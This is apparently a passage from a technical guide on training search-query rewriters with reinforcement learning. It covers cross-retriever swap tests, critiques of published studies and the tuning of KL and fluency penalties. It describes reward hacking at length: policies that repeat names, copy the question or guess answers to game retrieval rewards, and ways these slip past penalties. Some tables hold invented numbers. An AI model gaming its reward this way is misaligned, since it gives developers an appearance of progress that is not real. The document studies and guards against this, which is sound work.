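Confirmed exploits are worth keeping as test cases. *SearchArt* (2026) uses an automatic auditor to look for reward hacking in a search agent's training runs, and updates the auditor after each experiment. To be accepted, an updated auditor must catch at least 95% of the known and invented exploits in a test set and wrongly flag fewer than 5% of normal runs. The normal runs matter because an auditor that flagged every unusual query would also flag the keyword lists that work well with BM25.

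## Testing whether the learned queries work on another retriever

Checks during training use only the retriever that sets the reward. A swap test runs the learned queries on another retriever to show how much they depend on the original one.

### Running a swap test

For a swap test, the developer trains a policy against retriever A, saves its queries for a set of test questions, and runs the saved queries on retriever B. Both retrievers search the same documents, split into the same passages. The developer then compares B's score for the saved queries with three other scores on B:

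- the score for the original questions
- the score for rewrites by the same language model before reinforcement learning
- the score for a policy trained against B

The table shows how the results might look for three policies trained against A. All the nDCG@10 scores are invented.

| Queries | Score on A | Score on B | Share of B's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
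| Untrained model's rewrites | 0.42 | 0.47 | |
| Policy trained on B | | 0.60 | 100% |
| Trained on A, adds synonyms | 0.52 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Trained on A, writes keywords | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Trained on A, repeats names | 0.52 | 0.38 | −120% |

All three policies gain 0.12 on retriever A. On retriever B, the policy that adds synonyms achieves most of what a policy trained on B could. The keyword policy gains nothing, and the policy that repeats names does worse than searching with the plain question.

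On B, the keyword policy only scores the same as the original questions, but it beats the untrained model's rewrites by 0.03, so some of what it learned against A did help on B. Without the row for the untrained rewrites, the developer might conclude that nothing had transferred.

The test should run saved queries on B instead of letting the policy write new ones, because some prompts name the retriever and the policy may change its style when the prompt contains "Contriever" instead of "BM25". Testing whether the policy can adapt this way is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the old queries transfer.

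The choice of B also affects how well the test can identify the cause of a loss. If A is a BM25 engine that counts every repetition in the query, B could be the same engine with a limit on repetition. A loss on B would then point directly to repeated words. A dense retriever differs from BM25 in so many ways that a loss could have several causes, including a harmless mismatch of style.

### Query styles for four retrievers

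Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the queries that policies learn for different retrievers. They used GRPO, with nDCG@10 as the reward, to train rewriters against BM25 and three dense retrievers. One, Contriever, learned from pairs of passages taken from the same Wikipedia article, without human questions. The other two, the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the more capable Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, learned from labelled pairs of texts.

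The questions came from RAGBench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples from fields such as medicine, finance and technical support. Yuan and colleagues pooled its documents into one searchable collection. They also compared three kinds of prompt:

- The general prompt lists five rewriting methods and doesn't name the retriever.
- The exploratory prompt names the retriever, describes it briefly and asks the model to work out a strategy.
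- The specific prompt prescribes the strategy: keywords for BM25 and a pseudo-document for Contriever.

The table gives average nDCG@10 on a scale of 100.

| Retriever | Original question | General prompt | Exploratory prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | | |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.5 | 64.1 | | |

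Every policy's queries beat the original questions. With the general prompt, the gains were 8 to 9 points for BM25 and Contriever but only about 2.5 for the two retrievers trained on labelled pairs. Those two may have gained less because they already handled ordinary questions well.

The BM25 policy cut a question about Dwyane Wade's current team down to a few keywords. For "Who wrote God's Plan?", the Contriever policy wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph that named the answer, Drake.

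The Contriever policy with the exploratory prompt improved quickly in the first 50 training steps, but by around step 200 it had settled on keyword matching and stopped improving. It finished at 53.2, compared with 56.3 for the policy instructed to write pseudo-documents. Yuan and colleagues describe this as an early collapse onto a second-best strategy.

A 14-billion-parameter model found a better strategy with the same kind of prompt. Given the question "Is it possible to be white and latino?", it searched Contriever for "Being white and Latino" and scored 0.965. The query "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored only 0.542. The shorter query passes the reader test almost as easily as the question, so this looks like adaptation. But this is only one example, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how much phrasing queries as statements helped on average.

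The prompts make it harder to tell what the policies learned from the retrievers themselves. The exploratory prompt for BM25 already gives "keyword-based" as an example of a strategy, so the model had a hint when it worked out early in training that BM25 favours keywords, a result Yuan and colleagues find notable. The exploratory prompt for Contriever likewise instructs the model to think about what would look like the target documents. Comparing policies trained with the same general prompt would better isolate the retriever's influence.

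### What RE-MMD measures

Yuan and colleagues conclude that strategies learned for one retriever don't transfer reliably to others. Their evidence is a distance they call RE-MMD (Retrieval Environment Maximum Mean Discrepancy), which compares the successful queries from one retriever with the successful queries from another. The calculation needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two queries. If x and x′ are queries for one retriever and y and y′ are queries for the other, then:

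RE-MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The distance is large when queries learned for the same retriever resemble each other more than they resemble queries learned for the other retriever. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among the BM25 queries, 0.25 among the Contriever queries and 0.15 between the two sets. The squared distance is then 0.30 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.25. If the average similarity between the sets were 0.275, the distance would be zero.

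Yuan and colleagues use two kernels. The kernel for meaning embeds the queries with MiniLM and applies a function that falls towards zero as the embeddings move apart. The kernel for form represents each query by its words, weighted by rarity, and multiplies the weights of shared words. Multiplied by 100, the distances were typically under 2 for meaning and often over 20 for form, especially between BM25 and dense retrievers. Yuan and colleagues infer that transfer fails because the queries differ in style, not because the policies look for different information.

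The measure doesn't justify that inference. The two kernels have different scales, so a distance of 20 for form and 2 for meaning doesn't show that form differs ten times as much. The first kernel also has a width setting, and a large width makes all queries look similar.

RE-MMD also doesn't pair up queries written for the same question. If a policy swapped its queries between questions, the set of queries would stay the same, and so would the distance. A low distance in meaning therefore shows that the two sets cover similar topics overall, but not that each query preserves the meaning of its question.

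The measure of form actually measures vocabulary. The paragraph about "God's Plan" mentions an album, a year and a chart position, none of which appear in the question. These details increase the "form" distance, although they are added content.

Most importantly, RE-MMD does not measure loss in retrieval performance. Neither the main text nor the appendices give the score of one retriever's learned queries on another, so the paper does not test the claim that they fail to transfer. One of its results is weak evidence against the claim. The Contriever policy that settled on keywords still beat the original questions by 7.7 points, so keywords can evidently help on Contriever too. A BM25 policy might learn different keywords, but running them on Contriever would have been easy.

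Yuan and colleagues tested transfer to new questions and documents, but with the retriever unchanged. On the 14 datasets of BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, a rewriter trained on RAGBench raised Contriever's average nDCG@10 from 28.8 to 35.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt written for Contriever but no training, lowered it from 28.8 to 27.4. On HotpotQA, the better retrieval also raised a question-answering model's accuracy from 41.4% to 46.9%. The learned style therefore helped well beyond the training data, at least on the same retriever, though not on every dataset. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, the score fell from 83.4 to 77.3.

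### Smaller gains on dense retrievers

A swap test is hard to interpret if even a policy trained on B doesn't improve retrieval on B. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found several such cases when they replicated DeepRetrieval in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with separate policies for BM25 and for dense retrievers. Hit@20 is the share of questions with an answer string in the first 20 results.

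| Task and measure | Retriever | Original question | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Hit@20 | BM25 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Question answering, Hit@20 | E5-base-v2 (dense) | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Document search, nDCG@10 | BM25 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Document search, nDCG@10 | Contriever-msmarco (dense) | 56.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| Tool search, nDCG@10 | BM25 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
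| Tool search, nDCG@10 | dense | 29.9 | 29.8 | 29.0 |

Training against E5 did not raise the average score on question answering, so if a BM25 policy's queries also scored 79.8 on E5, that would not show that they had failed to transfer. The developer should choose questions on which B's own policy clearly improves the score. FEVER would be suitable, since the 3B policy raised Contriever's score on it from 75.8 to 85.5.

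In tool search, an AI agent looks for software tools it needs for a task. The reward was Completeness@10, which measures whether all the required tools are among the first ten results. With BM25, the 3B policy raised the score from 29.4 to 32.3. With the dense retriever, the 3B policy raised it only from 29.6 to 29.9, and the 7B policy lowered it to 29.4.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the policies wrote keyword-like queries that suited BM25 better than the dense retriever. They did not measure the queries' length or vocabulary, so this is a guess. It is also unclear why a policy trained against a dense retriever would learn a style that suits BM25. The policy may have collapsed early, as Yuan and colleagues' Contriever policy did, but that policy still gained several points.

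The fall from 29.9 to 29.0 may have a simpler explanation. The description of the tool-search training lists E5-base-v2 as the dense retriever, but the results table lists Contriever-msmarco. This may be a slip. If both are right, the policy was trained on one dense retriever and tested on another, and the fall would be the result of an accidental swap test. The test collection also contained different tools from those in training, so the fall could also come from the policy failing to adapt to new tools.

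For comparison, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write a passage for each question, without any further training, and added it to the question. On tool search, this raised nDCG@10 from 30.0 to 33.4 with BM25 and from 29.9 to 34.5 with the dense retriever. GPT-4o mini is a stronger model than the trained ones, so we can't learn much from this comparison about the value of training. But it shows that one style of query can help two very different retrievers, even though a passage looks nothing like a list of keywords.

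### Experiments that come close to a swap

Several studies use more than one retriever without testing whether queries learned with one work with another. *Grounding by Trying* (2024) describes LeReT, a method that samples search queries with several prompts and trains a model to prefer those that retrieve better documents. The paper also replaces ColBERTv2, a neural retriever, with the plain text search of Azure AI Search, a commercial service.

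Here, "replaced" means they repeated the sampling and training with the new retriever. On HotpotQA, with two searches per question, recall rose from 54.7% to 77.1% with ColBERTv2 and from 18.5% to 60.0% with Azure. These large gains show that the training method works with both retrievers. The experiment doesn't show how the queries learned for ColBERTv2 would do on Azure.

*CONQRR* (2021) comes closer, though it wasn't intended to test transfer. It rewrites a question from a conversation so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. Running Pyserini's BM25 at every training step would have been too complicated, so training used a simplified version called BM25-light, which splits words into pieces and doesn't strip word endings.

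The training task was also much easier than a real search. The policy earned reward if the right passage ranked first among at most 128 passages collected for a batch of 64 questions. The final test used full BM25 on a collection of 54 million passages.

The learned queries worked well on this test. A policy that started from a model trained on 10% of the human rewrites, and then learned only from the reward, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.383. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, so higher is better. A model trained on all the human rewrites, without reinforcement learning, scored 0.328, and the human rewrites themselves scored 0.398. This is good evidence that the learned queries transfer between similar retrievers. The scores on BM25-light would show whether any of the gain was lost.

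The same policy did worse on conversations from a source absent from training, where its mean reciprocal rank was 0.198, compared with 0.230 for the model trained on all the human rewrites. A policy can thus work with different scoring software and still do worse on questions from a new source, so a developer should test the two separately.

*CONQRR* also includes policies for a dense retriever. On the largest group of conversations, policies that learned only from the reward during reinforcement learning wrote queries averaging 28.2 tokens for the dense retriever and 11.2 for BM25. When training also included a small amount of imitation of human rewrites, the average was 12.1 tokens for both retrievers, the same as for humans. Queries from the two policies trained with imitation would probably transfer better between retrievers, but nobody ran them on each other's retriever.

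*ConvSearch-R1* (2025) likewise trains separate conversational rewriters for BM25 and for ANCE, a dense retriever, and tests transfer only between datasets. With BM25, a policy trained and tested on TopiOCQA had a mean reciprocal rank of 37.8 (on a scale of 100, counting only the first three results). A policy trained on another dataset, QReCC, scored 27.6 on the same test. The untrained model scored 4.8, so most of the improvement carried over.

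### A direct swap test

*Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports how learned queries scored on other retrievers. The researchers work at LG Uplus, a South Korean telecommunications company, and used 2,145 of its internal documents. A language model invented a situation and a question for each passage, which produced 2,980 long questions for the text retrievers. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using nDCG@3 as the reward, which scores only the first three results.

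They trained one policy against BM25, one against a dense retriever specialised for Korean, and one against a hybrid of the two. The hybrid runs both searches and merges the result lists by each document's rank. The table gives nDCG@3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Queries | On BM25 | On the dense retriever | On the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 72.9 | 74.1 | 81.9 |
| Untrained model's rewrites | 20.0 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
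| Policy trained on BM25 | 79.7 | 56.4 | 72.4 |
| Policy trained on the dense retriever | 10.3 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| Policy trained on the hybrid | 74.6 | 72.8 | 81.2 |

The BM25 policy gained 6.8 points on BM25 but lost 17.7 on the dense retriever. The dense policy did far worse on BM25, scoring 10.3 compared with 72.9 for the original questions. For these two policies, the results clearly support the view that learned queries don't transfer between retrievers.

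The BM25 policy scored 31 points higher than the untrained model on a retriever it had never used. Much of what it learned was therefore useful on both retrievers, although it may only have learned to avoid whatever ruined the untrained model's rewrites. The dense policy, however, scored below the untrained model on BM25.

The untrained scores are suspiciously low. A rewriter that lowers BM25's score from 72.9 to 20.0 is probably failing in some basic way, such as answering the question or leaving out half of it. Cha and colleagues don't explain these scores. They also don't show the dense policy's queries, which would help explain its score of 10.3. If the policy had drifted from Korean into English, for example, a multilingual dense retriever might still find the right passages, while BM25 would find almost none. Researchers who get a result like this should read the queries before attributing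 it to exploitation.

The dense policy scored 3.1 points below the original questions even on the retriever it was trained on. It had no gain to transfer, so its losses on another retriever are weak evidence of how successful queries would transfer. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of test questions, so the scores may come from questions used in training, which would inflate each policy's score on its own retriever.

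### A repeated phrase that earned reward

Cha and colleagues trained a fourth policy against ColQwen2.5, a dense retriever that embeds images of document pages. The policy raised nDCG@3 from 73.8 to 82.1, the largest gain in the study, and produced some of the strangest queries. Its rewrite of a question about how to cover a smart-home camera for privacy repeats, in one sentence after another, that the camera cover or the method for using it "needs to be expanded", then stops mid-sentence.

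This is a rare example of a recent language model improving its retrieval score with a heavily repetitive query. The query isn't clearly degenerate, because a reader could still tell that the user wanted to cover a camera, but the phrase about expanding adds nothing to the meaning. Cha and colleagues suggest that the repetition emphasises keywords, but they did not test the query without it, so it may not have contributed to the gain.

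On the text retrievers, this policy scored between 21.4 and 27.9, about as low as the untrained model. The questions changed along with the retriever, so these scores can't show whether the learned queries transfer. The policy's queries averaged 504 characters for its own questions but only 60 for the text questions, less than half the length of the questions themselves. The strange, repetitive queries never ran on BM25. A proper swap test would have run the saved queries on the text of the same pages.

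### Training against several retrievers

A developer who expects to change retrievers could train with more than one. The best evidence that this helps is the hybrid policy in Cha and colleagues' experiment. Compared with the original questions, its queries scored 1.7 points higher on BM25 and 1.3 points lower on the dense retriever, where they still beat those of the policy trained on that retriever alone. They also scored 3.8 points higher on the page-image retriever, although the policy's training included neither that retriever nor the questions used to test it. The policies trained on BM25 alone and on the dense retriever alone both lost more than 30 points on the page-image retriever.

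Cha and colleagues attribute the policy's gain on BM25 to the lexical half of the hybrid, but the policy also scored 0.7 points below the original questions on the hybrid. It may have transferred safely because its rewrites changed little that affected retrieval, rather than because it had learned a style that suits every retriever. Its queries, at 405 characters, were more than twice as long as the questions, so it wasn't simply copying them.

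*ConvSearch-R1* compares its results with an earlier rewriter, AdaCQR, which was trained using both lexical and dense retrieval. On TopiOCQA, AdaCQR had a mean reciprocal rank of 28.3 with BM25 and 38.5 with ANCE, while *ConvSearch-R1*'s policies, trained separately for each retriever, reached 37.8 and 50.5. The two systems also use different language models and training methods, so these scores don't isolate the effect of combined training. A fair test would train the same model once for each retriever and once for both.

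How a reward combines retrievers probably matters too. If the reward is based on a merged list of results, a document can rank high even if only one retriever found it, so a query that fails completely on the other retriever may still earn reward. The developer could instead run each query on both retrievers separately and calculate its gain over the original question on each.

Suppose one query gains 0.20 on BM25 and loses 0.10 on the dense retriever, while another gains 0.04 on both. If the reward is the average of the two changes, the first query scores higher (0.05 against 0.04), but if the reward is the worse of the two, the second does (0.04 against −0.10). None of these studies tried the second reward. Under it, copying the question always scores exactly zero, which is more than any rewrite that harms either retriever, so a policy that rarely finds a query that helps both may learn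 to copy.

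## Setting a KL or fluency penalty

Training against several retrievers still does not restrict how the query is worded. A KL or fluency penalty discourages unusual wording by lowering the reward for it. The penalty's strength, usually written β, has to match the scale of the reward, so a value that works in one system can be far too weak or too strong in another.

### The objective and its best policy

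Jiang and colleagues train DeepRetrieval to find the policy π that maximises the average value of

r(q, q′) − β · log(π(q′|q) / π_ref(q′|q))

- q is the user's question, and q′ is a query that the policy writes for it.
- r(q, q′) is the reward for that query.
- π(q′|q) is the probability that the policy writes q′ when it receives q.
- π_ref(q′|q) is the same probability under the reference model.
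- β is the strength of the penalty.

The KL divergence between the two models is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own queries. It is zero when both models give every query the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of objective and include the KL term to stabilise training and keep the text fluent.

The best possible policy for this objective is

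π*(q′|q) = π_ref(q′|q) · exp(r(q, q′) / β) / Z(q)

Z(q) is the sum of π_ref(q′|q) · exp(r(q, q′) / β) over all possible queries q′, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check that no policy does better, we can solve this formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the average of log(π/π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

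The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. A large β makes these factors similar and keeps the policy close to the reference model, while the reward dominates when β is small.

### A worked trade-off

Suppose a string of repeated names earns 0.1 more reward than a fluent question, but its log-probability under the reference model is 40 nats lower. The string is then e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, times less probable than the question. Eight tokens that are each about 150 times less probable are enough to produce this gap.

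Under the best policy, the log-odds of the degenerate string against the fluent question are 0.1/β − 40.

| β | Effect of the reward | Effect of the reference model | Log-odds of the degenerate string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +100 | −40 | +60 |
| 0.0025 | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| 0.01 | +10 | −40 | −30 |

As β rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the best policy goes from almost never writing the fluent question to almost never writing the degenerate string. The switch is abrupt, with the degenerate string's share of the two falling from 84% at β = 0.0024 to 18% at β = 0.0026.

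The comparison covers only two strings, but a policy can repeat names in many ways. If a million different strings earned the same extra reward and each was 40 nats less probable than the question, together they would be only about 26 nats less probable, and the break-even β would rise to about 0.0038.

Real training stops well short of the optimum. The main run of *GRASP* (2026), a search agent that can choose between keyword and semantic search, lasted 270 steps and covered about 17,280 prompts. A string with odds of 1 in 10^17 would practically never appear in a run that size, so training couldn't reinforce it directly. The policy would have to reach it in stages, for example by repeating a name once, then twice.

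Each stage must then raise the reward by at least as much as it raises the penalty. If repeating a name once lowers the query's log-probability by 5 nats, the repetition must add at least 0.05 to the reward at β = 0.01, but only 0.005 at β = 0.001. A low β therefore makes degenerate queries easier to reach, but doesn't guarantee them.

### How much a coefficient of 0.001 permits

The break-even β is the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, so it changes with the scale of the reward. Jiang and colleagues report one coefficient, 0.001, for rewards with very different scales. The table shows how far a query's log-probability can fall at that coefficient before the penalty cancels a given gain in reward.

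| Reward and algorithm | Example of a gain | Size of the gain | Improbability it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG, PPO | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.1 | 100 nats |
| DeepRetrieval's PubMed reward, PPO | recall from 60% to 70% | 1 | 1,000 nats |
| DeepRetrieval's PubMed reward, PPO | recall from 4% to 5% | 3.6 | 3,600 nats |
| nDCG, GRPO | 0.50 to 0.60 | 2, after rescaling | 2,000 nats |

Even at DeepRetrieval's limit of 500 tokens, a one-point gain in reward outweighs the penalty for making every token about seven times less probable. A penalty this weak can do little to block a string that reaches the next reward step.

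The PubMed policy without reasoning ended up repeating "ovarian atrophy" despite a KL penalty at this strength. The version with reasoning didn't, which suggests that the difference wasn't due to β.

The gain in the last row is larger because GRPO rescales the rewards before it subtracts the KL term. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), a paper on training models to answer questions from supplied documents, gives the usual form of this objective. If half of a group scores 0.50 and half scores 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are −1 and +1. Rescaling widens the gap from 0.1 to 2, so the same β is 20 times weaker than with unscaled rewards.

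In the Howard University group used earlier to explain GRPO, the rewards had a larger standard deviation, about 0.28, so dividing by it turns a reward gap of 0.1 into 0.36, which outweighs 360 nats. The formula for the best policy holds only roughly for GRPO, because the standard deviation changes as the policy does. If the rewards within each group become more similar during training, a fixed β has less effect.

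### How a fluency penalty differs

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL = average of −log π_ref(q′|q) − H(π)

The first term measures how improbable the policy's queries are under the reference model. The second, H(π), is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different queries. A KL penalty therefore discourages improbable queries and rewards variety. A fluency penalty includes only the first term, though it may use a different frozen language model.

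Suppose two fluent questions earn the same reward, and the reference model gives one a log-probability 1 nat higher than the other. Under a KL penalty, the best policy writes the more probable question 73% of the time and the other 27%. Under a fluency penalty, the best policy always writes the more probable one.

The policy's queries need to vary because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical queries. Maximising reward already tends to narrow the policy's output, and a fluency penalty narrows it further. An entropy bonus can counter this, and Jiang and colleagues include one in their PPO objective. If the bonus and the fluency penalty both have strength β, their sum is exactly the KL penalty of strength β, provided the frozen model that scores fluency is also the reference model and is given the same prompt.

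For the degenerate string in the worked example, both penalties break even at β = 0.0025, but they can differ a lot when queries have different lengths. A fluent question of 15 tokens at −2 nats each has a total log-probability of −30, while a keyword string of 3 tokens at −8 nats each has a total of −24, so a fluency penalty based on the total favours the keyword string. A KL penalty penalises the question less because it counts all the question's paraphrases together. If there are 22,000 equally probable paraphrases, their combined log-probability is about −20, which is higher than the keyword string's −24.

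Averaging per token would favour the question, at −2 against −8, but it would again let stock phrases inflate the fluency score, as they did in ActiveQA. Scoring the worst few tokens separately is one way to prevent this.

### Where both penalties fail

The reference model normally gets the same prompt as the policy, and that prompt may already call for odd queries. Jiang and colleagues' prompt for trivia questions mentions BM25, and both that prompt and the one for document search with BM25 include instructions to use Boolean operators and brackets. Given such instructions, the reference model will assign a high probability to "(Ron Dennis AND unemployed)" and may assign a lower one to a plain question. The KL penalty then keeps the policy close to the Boolean style.

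A separate language model that sees only the query would avoid this, but it would also penalise keyword lists that suit BM25. Another option is to give the reference model its own prompt that asks for a readable query, so that the penalty measures the distance from what the untrained model would write for a human reader. None of the search studies discussed in this section tested this.

Either penalty also discourages starting to repeat a word much more than continuing, because the repetition becomes easy to predict. Suppose the first "howard" adds 8 nats to the penalty, the second 6, the third 3 and every later one 0.5. The first three add 17 nats, but another twenty add only 10. At β = 0.001, those twenty lower the objective by 0.01, while each one gives the name more weight in a BM25 engine with no limit on repetition.

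Repetition isn't always predictable, though. In the collapsed search agents that Wu and colleagues studied, outputs with a perplexity above 50 were typically garbled or repeated a single word. A perplexity of 50 is an average of 3.9 nats per token, which is high for ordinary text. These were whole outputs from models whose language had broken down, so the perplexity of a working policy that repeats a name may be quite different.

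If the policy reasons before it writes the query, the KL penalty covers both the reasoning and the query. The policy could write "I will repeat the name for emphasis", which might add 10 nats. The reference model is also conditioned on this plan, so the repeated names that follow become much more probable and might add only 5 more. The total would then be 15 nats instead of 40, which raises the break-even β from 0.0025 to 0.0067. This risk is inferred from how the penalty works.

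Long reasoning also makes a rise in the query's KL divergence harder to see in the logged average. An extra 40 nats in a 20-token query is 2 nats per token, but only 0.18 nats per token when averaged over the query and 200 tokens of unchanged reasoning. *GRASP*'s training code labels every token as either the policy's own text or retrieved text. A developer could add a label for query tokens, then measure their KL divergence separately or give it a larger weight.

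Finally, a fluent query can be about the wrong thing. "Which university did Toni Morrison's father attend?" would pass any fluency check, although it omits the clue about the Nobel Prize. A KL penalty is somewhat better because the reference model is also given the original question and would rarely generate that query. But changing 1993 to 1994 might add only 5 nats to the KL term, which would lower the reward by 0.005 at β = 0.001. Hedging is hard to catch for a similar reason, and the wordier candidate in *CoRe* had the lower surprisal.

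An unbounded reward could also make the KL penalty too small to matter. Moving 1% of a policy's output to a string with a reference log-probability of −50 adds about 0.44 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.0044 at β = 0.01. If that string earned a reward of 1,000, the average reward would rise by about 10. nDCG cannot exceed 1, so the same change would raise the average by at most 0.01, and the problem is much less serious for ordinary retrieval rewards.

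### What experiments with search agents show

Published coefficients are small. DeepRetrieval and *O²-Searcher* (2025), a search agent trained with GRPO, both use 0.001, and *GRASP* uses 0.0001. QueStER and *Harness-1* (2026), another search agent, set the coefficient to zero. Wu and colleagues do too, citing earlier work arguing that a model trained for long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway, so there is no need to hold it there.

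Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of training with and without a KL term in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*. They reran Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a dense retriever. They trained each version for 300 steps with five outputs per question. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

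| Version | Average of seven datasets | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL term | 0.388 | 0.662 | 0.374 |
| KL term on all tokens | 0.398 | 0.625 | 0.428 |
| KL term only on tokens from good outputs that had become less probable | 0.429 | 0.673 | 0.433 |

The plain KL term improved the average by 0.010, helping on HotpotQA but hurting on TriviaQA. That gain is small compared with the variation between setups, since the paper's main results list Search-R1 at 0.336 instead of 0.388. The selective version did better, and Li and colleagues think it protects useful behaviour without restricting exploration as much.

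However, their KL term compares the policy with its own previous version, not with a frozen reference model. It limits how far the policy moves in one update but not over the whole run, so queries could still drift a long way in small steps. For the same reason, their coefficient of 0.1 isn't comparable with DeepRetrieval's 0.001.

Wu and colleagues report that adding a KL penalty to the Search-R1 setup did not prevent training collapse. They don't give the coefficient or the results, so the penalty may have been too weak.

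*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) penalizes the agent when outputs that were at least as good as their group's average become less probable. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter agent collapsed at around step 200. A penalty strength of 0.01 delayed the collapse to around step 220, and a strength of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps.

When Wu and colleagues tried the same method, it prevented collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and raised the average F1 from 49.15 to 54.70. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model, it never produced a usable checkpoint. Wu and colleagues think the penalty restricted exploration too much, so a penalty strength that works for one model may be too high for another.

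None of these studies compares the wording of queries with and without a KL penalty towards a frozen model. They measure answers and training stability, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect on degenerate queries. An agent could train without collapsing and still write queries like "howard howard university".

### Analogies from other tasks

In experiments outside search, the effect of β can be unpredictable. *iGRPO* (2026) trained models on reasoning problems with several values of β, including zero. The best overall score, 70.23%, came at β = 0.0001, but the differences were small enough that the developers chose zero to save computation.

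In *Where to Look* (2026), a model explores a scene to reach a given viewpoint. Reinforcement learning lowered its success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% with a penalty weight of β = 0.05, and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty limited the decline but didn't prevent it.

A stronger penalty doesn't always produce cleaner text. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared penalty weights of β = 0.04 and β = 0.001. With the larger value, the model wrote very long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 training steps. The smaller value gave stable answer lengths and slightly better scores on three of the four tasks. The paper shows only one run for each setting, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

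### Choosing β

The audit queries written before training can give a rough starting value. For each one, the developer computes its reward gain over a sound query and its drop in log-probability under the reference model, then divides the first by the second. With GRPO, the reward gain has to be divided by a typical group's standard deviation first. The result is the β at which that query would stop paying. These numbers are invented:

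| Query | Reward gain over the fluent question | Drop in log-probability | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|
| name repeated five times | 0.10 | 40 nats | 0.0025 |
| good keyword query | 0.12 | 25 nats | 0.0048 |
| list of several intents | 0.05 | 5 nats | 0.010 |
| guessed answer alone | 0.30 | 15 nats | 0.020 |

A β of 0.003 or 0.004 would discourage the repeated name and still allow the good keyword query. No value of β can keep the keyword query while blocking the list of intents or the guessed answer, because those two gain more reward per nat than the keyword query does. Preventing them requires a better reward or some other measure.

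The developer can then train the same model with several values around this estimate, including zero, and plot the retrieval gain against the drift measurements. The gain should come from a measure that training didn't use. A sweep might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| β | Gain in nDCG@10 | Queries that repeat a content word | Queries that pass the reader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 45% | 55% |
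| 0.0003 | 0.12 | 41% | 58% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 24% | 74% |
| 0.003 | 0.10 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 3% | 96% |

A penalty of 0.003 is the natural choice here. Compared with no penalty, it reduces the gain by 0.02 and raises the share of queries that pass the reader test from 55% to 90%. Increasing the penalty to 0.01 halves the remaining gain and adds only five percentage points to that share. If people never read the queries and the retriever won't change, a developer might reasonably prefer 0.001 or even zero.

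If the gain disappears as fast as the degenerate queries do, most of it probably came from exploiting the retriever or the reward. In that case, changing β won't help, and the developer should revisit the reward and the labels.

Runs with the same β can also differ by chance, so the developer should run each value near the final choice at least two or three times. The developer should also plot several checkpoints from every run, because a strong penalty may only slow training. If an early checkpoint from the run without a penalty also gains 0.10 and passes the reader test 90% of the time, stopping early works just as well and avoids running the reference model.

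## Adding rules and changing what the model is asked to write

A KL or fluency penalty discourages all unusual wording, so it can also suppress useful keyword queries. A rule can target a single fault, such as copying the question or repeating a word. But a policy trained with a rule learns to avoid triggering it, and can often do that without correcting the fault.

### When the policy copies the question

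*SAGE* used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite questions for BGE-base, a dense retriever, with a reward based on nDCG@10. In its reproductions of earlier methods, including DeepRetrieval's, the policies tended to end up returning the question unchanged.

They say copying the original question is safe because a strong retriever already does well with it. Rewriting is riskier because many retrievers have been trained on the benchmarks themselves, which makes them sensitive to phrasing, so even a sound rewrite can score much lower. Some earlier prompts also encouraged copying by telling the model to keep the question if it couldn't improve it.

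The developers wrote a prompt that encourages rewriting and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the query was identical to the question. On HotpotQA, where the original questions scored 0.663, the results were:

| Training setup | nDCG@10 | Questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt plus the penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

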